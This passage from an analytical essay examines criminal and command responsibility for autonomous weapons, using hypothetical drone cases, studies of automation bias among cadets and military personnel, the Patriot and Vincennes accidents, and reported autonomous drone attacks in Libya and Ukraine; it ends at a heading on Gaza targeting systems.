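Other courts can apply a lower standard. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the ICRC's commentary says this includes recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal agreed in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb troops that shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. A national court that follows the Protocol could therefore convict a reckless commander whom the ICC would have to acquit.

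The Protocol is also narrower because its attack crimes require death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute criminalizes the attack itself (Opinio Juris, *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2022).

The legal scholar Marta Bo doubts that a lower standard would solve the problem. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she thinks even *dolus eventualis* would be missing in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what people are aware of. People who rely on software may never think about the particular risk to civilians. A recklessness standard would therefore cover commanders who knew about a fault and ignored it, but not those who trusted the weapon.

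### Twelve drones and a water tanker

In a hypothetical case, enemy fuel trucks are driving along a desert road, and a commander orders an operator to launch twelve autonomous drones with a target profile for fuel trucks. Eleven hit fuel trucks. The twelfth destroys a civilian water tanker and kills its driver.

The drones had passed realistic tests, and reconnaissance showed only military vehicles on the road. Neither the commander nor the operator intended to attack a civilian or expected it to happen, so neither committed a crime. Command responsibility would not apply even if the drone counted as a subordinate, because the commander had no reason to expect the error. After the strike, however, Buchan and Tsagourias would require her to have the fault corrected or ground the drones.

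**A known error rate.** The test report says that 2 per cent of the drones strike a water tanker by mistake on roads like this one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such strike in a group of twelve is:

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22, or 22 per cent

This is far from virtual certainty, so a conviction at the ICC is unlikely. The proportionality crime does not help the prosecutor either, because the commander could expect an average of 0.24 wrong strikes, which would hardly be "clearly excessive" for destroying about a dozen fuel trucks. Before a court that accepts recklessness, the result depends on whether she had a good reason to take the risk. Her defence would be much weaker if she had a spare reconnaissance drone that could have checked the road and did not bother to send it.

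But a general who plans to launch 200 of these drones in a month faces about a 98 per cent chance of at least one wrong strike, so he is nearly certain that the campaign will hit a civilian tanker. Article 30 does not specify whether a court should consider each launch or the whole campaign. It would be strange to say that the general intends an attack on civilians when none of his officers does, but also strange to let him avoid liability by dividing one large attack into many small ones.

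Just before the launch, the operator tells the commander that one of the twelve vehicles on the road is a village's water tanker and that the drones cannot distinguish it from a fuel truck. Each drone is programmed to attack a different vehicle, so one will hit the tanker. The commander orders the launch anyway.

The commander is now virtually certain that a civilian will come under attack, which makes this the strongest case for direct liability. She might argue that the convoy was her target and the tanker was incidental damage. It would then be hard for the prosecutor to show that one death was clearly excessive for eleven fuel trucks. But a drone singled out the tanker and struck it, and she knew this would happen, so the better charge seems to be that she directed an attack at a civilian.

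Her guilt could still depend on how many vehicles were in the convoy. If there were twenty and the drones could not tell them apart, the tanker's chance of being hit would be 12 in 20, or 60 per cent. The ICC might then have to acquit her, even though she would have made nearly the same choice.

The operator may be guilty too, since he launched the drones knowing what the commander knew. In that case, the commander's superior could be liable under Article 28 if he should have known what was about to happen and did nothing. Command responsibility would add little to the case against the commander herself, because when both forms of liability apply to the same conduct, courts have convicted on direct liability and treated the defendant's rank as a reason for a heavier sentence.

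If the warning comes after the launch and the commander ignores a working recall button, she has failed to act rather than knowingly launched an unlawful attack. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* presents Bo's research on whether this is a war crime. According to Opinio Juris, the answer depends largely on whether a legal system treats omissions as equivalent to acts, which seems to happen only for crimes that require a result. The driver's death could therefore support a charge under the Protocol's rules, but it is less clear that the commander "directed" an attack under the Rome Statute.

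The same error occurred seven days earlier, when one of twelve drones hit another water tanker, and nobody has corrected the software. Spadaro thinks the first malfunction might not be a war crime, but that it puts the operator and the superior on notice. The superior might then have to ground the system until engineers reprogram it.

One error in twelve is weak evidence of the true error rate. Even if the rate is one in twelve, the chance of another wrong strike among the next twelve drones is about 65 per cent. That makes the launch look reckless, but it probably does not satisfy Article 30. Spadaro herself says that the superior is liable only if a subordinate then commits a war crime with the required mental state. If the operator merely hopes that the drones will do better this time, the ICC may have no crime to attribute to his superior.

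Existing case law does not make new commanders liable for failing to punish crimes committed under their predecessors. But Buchan and Tsagourias would require a new commander who learns of a weapon's earlier crimes to have it reassessed, reprogrammed or decommissioned.

The table gives the likely results for the commander, with state responsibility for comparison.

| What she knew | Direct liability | Command responsibility today | If the drone counted as a subordinate | State responsibility |
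|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | None | None | None, if she acts on the error afterwards | Doubtful |
| A 2 per cent error rate | Unlikely at the ICC, possible where recklessness is enough | None without a crime by the operator | Possible, if she took no precautions | Possible |
| The operator's warning | Likely | Adds little for her, but may reach her superior | Likely, but unnecessary | Likely |
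| Last week's error | Uncertain at the ICC, likely where recklessness is enough | None without a crime by the operator | Likely | Likely |

A court-martial could also try her for dereliction of duty in the last three cases, if she had ignored a defined duty to check the road or to ground the drones.

### Proposals to extend the doctrine

Treating drones as subordinates would matter most in the cases of the known error rate and last week's error, where the commander had a warning but no criminal intent. Buchan and Tsagourias would do this by reinterpreting existing law. Spadaro describes other routes, including amending the Rome Statute, adopting a new treaty, and changing military manuals and penal codes until the new practice becomes customary law. Scholars such as Peter Margulies and Neha Jain have proposed new versions of the doctrine for autonomous weapons. James Kraska prefers a broader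 idea of "command accountability", which includes administrative measures as well as criminal trials.

Spadaro objects that a commander could become liable simply because she was supposed to be in control, which would violate the principle that nobody should be punished without guilt. Critics already complain that under command responsibility, people are convicted of murder or rape for failing to supervise others, and if it were extended to machines, there would not even be a guilty subordinate.

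The fairness objection is weaker against Buchan and Tsagourias than against a rule of automatic liability. On their approach, a commander is liable only if she should have known about the danger and failed to take reasonable measures, so a commander who had no warning would not be liable. A better objection is that convicting a commander would be misleading, because the court would hold her responsible for an intentional attack on civilians when nobody had intended one.

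Treating the weapon as a soldier could also help the defence. Crootof notes that if we compare an autonomous weapon to a rogue soldier, the person who deployed it is directly liable only if she ordered the unlawful act or otherwise contributed to it directly. Defence lawyers could then argue that the drone decided on its own to attack the tanker, and draw attention away from the launch.

Amending Article 28 would be slow because seven-eighths of the International Criminal Court's member states must ratify the change before it takes effect. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members.

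A separate offence would avoid many of these problems. States could make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it will attack civilians, or to keep using it after such an attack without having the cause investigated. This would cover the commander who ignored last week's error, and perhaps the one who did not check the road, without treating the drone as a soldier. It would not cover a commander who never learned about the fault.

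Spadaro doubts that changing the doctrine is necessary or useful. She would rather ensure that a person has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for what it does, because that person's superiors could then be liable under the doctrine as it stands. This works only if the operator has the time and information to notice the water tanker and stop the attack.

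## Whether human supervisors can still judge, foresee and stop attacks

The views described so far all rely on people who can judge attacks before approving them, foresee what a weapon will do, or stop it when it goes wrong, like the operator who is supposed to notice the water tanker. These views are weaker if people can't do this when working with a machine that is fast and usually right. Researchers have recently tested some of these abilities in cadets and military personnel, and the results seem to conflict.

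### Experiments on trusting the machine

Someone who relies too much on a machine may accept a bad recommendation, which psychologists call an error of commission, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, which is an error of omission. People also sometimes reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

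For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

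In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer correctly, wrong advice from the algorithm led the cadets to switch to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for differences in AI knowledge and skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The civilians took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools.

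The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, much more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably misleading. The calculation uses about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant and there was nothing to reject.

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky report better evidence of aversion to software in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close copy of a real targeting support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike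 would cause a lot of incidental harm. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The experiments showed no automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The Israeli result measures how willing people were to act on the software's recommendations, not how well they could spot its mistakes. An officer who rejects a fifth of all recommendations at random is averse to the software, but still accepts four-fifths of the mistaken ones.

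*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which trainee officers in Australia played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Fifty-four watched clear video clips and 27 watched blurred ones. Some clips carried labels like those that recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a significant effect on decisions to shoot, although an experiment this small could have missed a moderate effect. In one series, participants did far worse when a person carried an oddly shaped camera instead of a rifle, and even then a correct label made no significant difference.

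Civilian participants deferred to a robot much more often in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). They saw eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol had accompanied one of the images. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their judgement 58.3 per cent of the time, and the 423 online did so 67.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online.

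The West Point cadets probably differed from Holbrook's participants partly because they could check the machine's answer more easily. The cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a vague memory. But people sometimes accept mistakes that they could easily have seen. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), volunteers classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. Unaided participants misclassified one kind of image 4 per cent of the time, while those whose software gave wrong advice about those images misclassified them 35 per cent of the time.

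Officers also have to judge proportionality, which means weighing lives against military advantage. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

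Every cadet received advice, so perhaps some would have changed their minds without it when asked again. Still, it is worrying if an officer's view of how many civilian deaths are acceptable depends on which consideration an adviser mentioned last. A human adviser has the same effect on one officer, but software could give the same advice to every officer in an army.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

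The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than any army should accept. Many of the Australian trainees stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. A working system might be wrong one time in a hundred, and people may be less alert to its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' 8.3 per cent may therefore be too optimistic for real operations.

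The West Point survey took about 12 minutes, and the Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds each. Participants weren't tired, no lives were at risk, and no superior was demanding more targets. But unlike the participants, real officers may know the area, can ask a colleague, and have stronger reasons to be careful.

An army's procedures may also matter more than its officers' psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if staff have standing instructions to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from senior officers' decisions. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this source of error.

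The evidence is weakest for autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, where the supervisor has to notice without a prompt that an attack is going wrong. Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission (following wrong advice), because participants always received advice before they could revise an answer. None of the other experiments with cadets or military personnel tested whether a supervisor would stop a weapon that was already attacking the wrong target.

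### Attention, skill and time

Automation bias is partly a reasonable shortcut. Checking a recommendation takes effort and usually confirms it. An officer who stops checking saves that effort and, for a while, sees no bad results. After fifty correct recommendations, the fifty-first seems safe too. As the software improves, officers have less reason to start checking again.

People who only monitor a machine also lose attention. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. If a weapon picks the wrong target once in 500 attacks, its supervisor may go weeks without seeing a mistake and then have only a few seconds to recognise one.

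Long reliance on software can also affect how well people work without it. After researchers removed the software in the experiment with the cells, participants who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24 per cent of the affected images, compared with 6 per cent among people who had worked unaided throughout. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes similar errors, which did not decline as participants continued without help. The participants seem to have learned the software's mistakes, so an officer who trained with faulty recognition software might be a poor judge of its errors. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's related worry that soldiers who rely on decision aids will lose practice in moral judgement.

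*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports, as its title indicates, that people in a hurry rely more on automated advice. It also reviews earlier work in which people matched faces with about 60 per cent accuracy after seeing them for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90 per cent after two seconds. An officer under time pressure may therefore judge less well and follow the machine more, which would make the human check weakest when recommendations arrive fastest.

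### Eighty-six seconds per target

American forces claimed to have struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. If software recommended that many targets in 24 hours, a single approver working the whole time would have about 86 seconds for each. If ten approvers were on duty at all times and divided the targets among them, each target would get about 14 minutes. If each of the ten worked only an eight-hour shift, each target would get less than five minutes.

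Whether 86 seconds is enough depends on what the supervisor has to judge. The West Point cadets needed only a few seconds to recognise an aircraft, but it takes much longer to find out whether a family is sleeping in the building next to a rocket launcher. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, imagines a commander with ninety seconds to judge a recommendation from a model that he did not build or review and cannot fully audit.

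We can estimate how many wrong recommendations would survive review. Assume that 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that approvers miss a fixed share of the errors they could see:

wrong strikes = wrong recommendations × share that approvers miss

The approver cannot detect some errors, for instance when irrigation pipes look exactly like a rocket launcher in the only available image. The last column assumes that 25 of the 100 errors are of this kind and that the approver misses all of them.

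| How approvers perform | Share of visible errors missed | Wrong strikes if all errors are visible | Wrong strikes if 25 errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the West Point cadets | 8.3% | 8 | 31 |
| Like the young civilians in the same comparison | 18.2% | 18 | 39 |
| Like Holbrook's laboratory participants | 58.3% | 58 | 69 |
| They approve everything | 100% | 100 | 100 |

These numbers are rough. The cadets' rate appears to leave out cases where a cadet had made the same mistake before hearing the advice, so the true number of surviving errors would be higher. Holbrook's rate includes cases where the robot happened to be right.

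Replacing the civilians with the cadets cuts wrong strikes by more than half if all errors are visible, but by only about a fifth if a quarter are invisible. Adding a second approver has the same limitation. Two cadets who judged independently would together miss fewer than one of the 100 errors if all were visible, but if 25 were invisible, they would still miss those 25. In that case, an army would do better to obtain another image than to add another approver.

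More accurate software could reduce wrong strikes even if the people approving them became careless. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and approvers missed 58.3 per cent of those, about 6 wrong strikes would follow, fewer than the 8 in the first row. But the approvers would have stopped only about 4 errors in a whole day, so a signature on a strike would be weak evidence that anyone had seriously considered it.

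A reviewer also sees only what the software presents. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out competing explanations and shows the commander a single best target. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees the alternatives but gives them too little weight. An officer could therefore review a target carefully for 14 minutes and still approve a bad one.

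An army does not have to approve 1,000 targets a day. Shereshevsky emphasises that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. He is concerned that fast software removes a practical limit on destruction, because armies could once attack only the targets they had time to find. A general with ten approvers can slow down or recruit more. If he does neither, he has chosen how little time each decision gets, and investigators can hold him to account for that choice more easily than they can reconstruct what an approver was thinking.

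### Patriot and *Vincennes*

The accidents involving the Patriot and the *Vincennes* show why it is not enough to tell crews to trust machines less, or more.

In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the system's very broad criteria for such missiles. The battery received no identification signal from the aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

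In April 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software.

In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, although the ship's Aegis system had the right data. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation gave a slightly different account, in which Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had transmitted a military one. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew feared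 an attack from the air. They seem to have misread the data because of what they expected, rather than deliberately overruling the system.

A more sceptical Patriot crew might have saved the Tornado. On the *Vincennes*, scepticism towards Aegis would have made things worse, and the crew needed someone to recheck the airliner's altitude. A human was in the loop in both cases, but the approval step did not prevent either aircraft from being shot down.

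People can also make this kind of mistake without an automated system. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. The reports agreed, but observers who all expect an enemy may make the same mistake. Ramos thinks software might have flagged contradictions in the reports, though he opposes letting it decide.

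### Predicting what a learned weapon will do

A commander who cannot check each target may still be able to foresee how a weapon will behave, but this is harder if the weapon uses a neural network instead of a signal library like the Harpy's. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain that such a network contains millions or billions of numbers, which makes it difficult to identify the conditions that lead to a particular result.

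They also warn that performance can decline quickly when real scenes differ from the training images. Ramos gives the example of a war-zone street full of rubble and burned-out vehicles, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He thinks autonomous weapons might work over the open ocean or at high altitude, but could never replace human judgement in close ground combat. Recognition software is improving fast, so "never" may be too strong. But a street like that can vary in more ways than engineers can photograph in advance, and the child's purpose may not be visible in any image.

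An enemy can also create unfamiliar scenes on purpose. Small stickers on a stop sign can cause a self-driving car to misidentify it, and soldiers already use camouflage and decoys. If software fails on only 1 per cent of test images, an enemy who discovers what those images have in common can reproduce it every day. As with the farmers' pipes, the commander then learns very little from the average error rate. She would need to know how the weapon performs against someone trying to fool it.

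Most AI systems stop learning before deployment. If one keeps learning, its earlier tests may no longer apply, and an enemy could distort what it learns, as Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns. An army can avoid this by freezing the software, but even unchanged software may become less reliable as the enemy buys new vehicles or repaints old ones.

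Testing can establish how often a frozen system makes mistakes in conditions like those of the test, but this takes many trials. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 1 per cent of the vehicles it meets. Its chance of completing 300 independent trials without an error is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent

Engineers would need about 300 trials without an error to claim, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that a system's error rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. To claim the lower rate for each combination of ten kinds of vehicle and five kinds of terrain, they would need about 150,000. Simulations can supply that many, but the simulated scenes depend on what the engineers expect a battlefield to look like.

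Supervisors who know a weapon's overall test score would still know little about how it behaves in scenes that nobody thought to include in the tests. A commander might therefore learn more from a list of untested conditions than from the score. The list would also help an investigator, because an officer who launched the weapon in one of those conditions could hardly claim that its failure was unforeseeable.

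### What could help

The West Point results give some reason to think that training helps, but simple warnings may not be enough. In the experiment with the cells, participants warned that the software could err still misclassified 32 per cent of the affected images while using it, hardly fewer than unwarned participants. The warning was more useful after the researchers removed the software, when warned participants misclassified only 15 per cent.

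Practice with real mistakes might work better. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice them. An army could similarly add false targets to its approvers' queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching a weapon, and measure how many each approver catches. This would keep approvers alert and replace the guesses in the table above with actual rates. A commander could also see when her approvers are too tired or overloaded to check targets properly.

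**Interfaces.** Software can ask people for their own judgement before showing them a recommendation. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears. But participants in both the West Point and Holbrook experiments judged first, and Holbrook's still deferred to the advice in most disagreements. Having good evidence of their own seems to matter more than whether people judge first.

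Explanations can provide some of that evidence. In the Israeli experiments, more detail removed the participants' reluctance to act on the software's information. That is an improvement only if they became more willing to act on good recommendations but not on bad ones. Kahn and colleagues warn that some explanations, including overly simple ones, can increase misplaced trust. An approver probably needs the raw image, its age and the next most likely interpretation more than a paragraph explaining why the software is right.

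**Limits on area and time.** Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes weapons under development whose operators set the types of target and a "kill box", the area within which the weapon may attack. If the box contains only a fenced military airfield and the attack lasts ten minutes, it hardly matters whether the weapon can recognise a school bus. Limits also make testing easier, because engineers can concentrate on the terrain, weather and vehicles the weapon is likely to meet there. This remedy seems the most reliable because it depends least on people staying alert during the attack. It is also the most restrictive, since it rules out long searches through towns, where an army might most want a weapon that can tell vehicles apart.

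A supervisor with the power to abort an attack may lack the time, the radio link or the information to use it. If a munition begins its dive 1,000 metres from a target and travels at 50 metres a second, its supervisor has 20 seconds to stop it. He might need 5 seconds to notice the dive, 10 to examine the image and 2 to send the command, which leaves 3 to spare. He cannot properly check two munitions that dive at the same moment, and he cannot stop either if the enemy jams the radio link. He may also see the same mistaken label that led the weapon to attack and have no reason to doubt it.

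The power to abort is more useful after a first mistake. If one of twelve drones hits a water tanker while the others are still searching, the commander may have several minutes to recall them. If she does not, it would be reasonable to ask her why, but much less reasonable to blame the operator for failing to save the tanker in the three seconds he had.

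## What recent wars show about human involvement in targeting

Armed forces have used targeting support systems on a large scale in Gaza and Iran, and at least two attacks in Ukraine reportedly involved weapons that chose their own targets. Real wars involve conditions that the experiments leave out, such as exhausted staff and superiors who want more targets. But the evidence from these wars is much weaker than the experimental evidence, because most of it comes from anonymous officials or from one side in the war. The main questions in each case are what the machine did, what people did, how well this has been established, and whether anyone has been held accountable for the harm.

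### An early claim from Libya

In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had attacked retreating fighters the year before, using drones and loitering munitions such as the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Many news outlets nevertheless took the report as describing the first killing by an autonomous weapon. *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, notes that nobody has confirmed a death since. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to press a button before the Kargu-2 attacks.

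The panel mainly described what the weapon could do. As with the Altius, blame depends on how the people who launched the weapon had set it, and no public log or video shows this. No victim was confirmed either, so there was nothing for anyone to answer for.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The claim from Ukraine is more specific. In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had tested ten fully autonomous quadcopters about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy organised.

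According to Glavcom's summary, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode. In this mode, software searched a chosen stretch of the front and attacked whatever it recognised. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Afterwards the Ukrainians sent piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

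If the account is true, people chose the place, the time and the mode, and the machines then selected and attacked targets themselves, which makes them autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop.

Tom's Hardware calls this the most compelling evidence yet that an AI alone has killed people. That may be right, but the earlier evidence from Libya was weak. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government in Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and the claim rests on the word of one man, whose company makes drones. No video shows the attack. Operators of the piloted drones saw bodies and a wrecked truck, but on such a heavily contested part of the front, other weapons could have killed the people and wrecked the truck. It is also unclear what most of the ten drones hit, if anything.

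There are some reasons to believe Kokhanovskyy. If he had invented the test to boost sales, he would probably have claimed more than two dead soldiers and a truck. His account is also awkward for his government, because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He said the army had not used the mode widely because of this ban, and that officials were discussing with drone companies whether to relax it. An officer from another unit, who had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his pilots always keep a human in the loop.

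Nobody has alleged an unlawful death, since enemy soldiers are lawful targets. But a weapon that attacks everything it recognises would presumably attack a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. Under the ICRC's test, the officer who ordered the launch had to be satisfied in advance that every strike in the area would be lawful. He might reasonably have believed that no civilians were left there, but he could hardly have known that no one was wounded.

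That makes blame easier to assign in theory here than in Sparrow's imaginary case. If the drones did kill a wounded man, the blame would fall on whoever chose to send them into that area in that mode, much as it would fall on whoever laid a minefield. In practice, nobody outside the Ukrainian forces knows who made that choice or what that person knew about the area.

### The fuel station in Zaporizhzhia

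On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a fuel station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *New York Times* reporter Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reconstructed the attack from interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. They told him that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to this station and, once close, to choose the exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise from training images.

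The evidence is considerably better than for Bakhmut, though it comes mostly from the Ukrainian side. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones flew in a group of about six, had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside, whose memory the Russians had not encrypted. The memory held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that, according to the investigators, listed the kinds of object the drone would attack.

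Outsiders have checked only part of this. The *Times* photographed computers from two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed their identity. Meduza notes that the article does not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people. The computer alone is weak evidence of autonomy because it has several uses. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that Ukrainian intelligence also found an Nvidia Jetson in a Shahed attack drone, but that analysts only believe it helps recognise targets. The code would be the best evidence of autonomy, but so far only Ukrainian investigators have described it.

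Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. It is still a poor example of a responsibility gap, because people chose the fuel station and trained the drone to find propane tanks. A fuel station is a civilian object unless the army uses it. Skai's *Νέος στόχος της Ρωσίας* reports that the city's deputy mayor says the stations under attack have no military importance, and that she counted 54 attacks on them in the 24 days up to 27 July. If she is right, whoever ordered the attack directed it at a civilian object, and is equally guilty whether that person or the drone chose between a tank and a pump.

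The drone's choice of target may not have caused the deaths. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the drone failed to steer around a building near the station and exploded there. A human pilot could have made the same mistake. The operators probably did not intend to kill these three people, but anyone who launches an explosive drone at a working fuel station in a city knows that people are likely to be there.

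Ukrainian police opened a criminal case over that day's attacks for violations of the laws of war and intentional killing, according to IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. The Russian leadership denies that its forces deliberately attack civilian infrastructure, according to Radio Svoboda's *Російський дрон атакував АЗС у Запоріжжі, є поранені*. No suspect has publicly faced trial. The main obstacle to a trial is that the suspects are in Russia or in its army, which would also be true if a pilot had steered the drone.

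### Why pilots leave the loop

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands back. A jammer drowns out these signals with radio noise. The pilot needs the video most near the target, but the connection usually fails there because the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers.

One solution is to let the pilot choose a target while the link still works, then have the drone steer itself the rest of the way. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on its target and resists jamming, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. At that rate, if 20 of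 100 piloted drones would succeed, 60 to 80 would succeed with autonomous navigation.

Drones that lock on like this are not autonomous weapons, because a person still chooses the target. But the pilot may lose the ability to call off the attack. CSIS reports that drones once recognised targets from about 300 metres and now do so from an average of one kilometre in combat. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. If the link fails once the drone has locked on, a civilian car therefore has about three times as long to pull up beside the target while the pilot is unable to call off the attack. Jamming seems to remove the pilot's ability to cancel an attack before it removes the human choice of target.

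A shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure for autonomy. Drone pilots have become prime targets. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, and that frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". He wanted operators to be able to work from anywhere in the country at first, and drones to eventually become fully autonomous.

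Neither pressure would be decisive alone. Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, but their pilots must stay within a cable's length of the fighting. Operators who work from another city are safer, but they need a long radio or internet connection that the enemy can attack at its far end. An autonomous drone needs neither a cable nor a nearby pilot, so an army that both lacks pilots and faces heavy jamming has a strong reason to want one.

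The number of targets matters too. Avengers, a Ukrainian targeting support system, can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, or one every 50 seconds, though people still confirm the targets. The Cipher Brief expresses concern that exhausted analysts will approve targets they can't properly re-examine. It expresses less concern about Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. This seems sensible because an interceptor attacks objects in the air, and waiting for approval could let an attack drone hit a block of flats.

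### Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza

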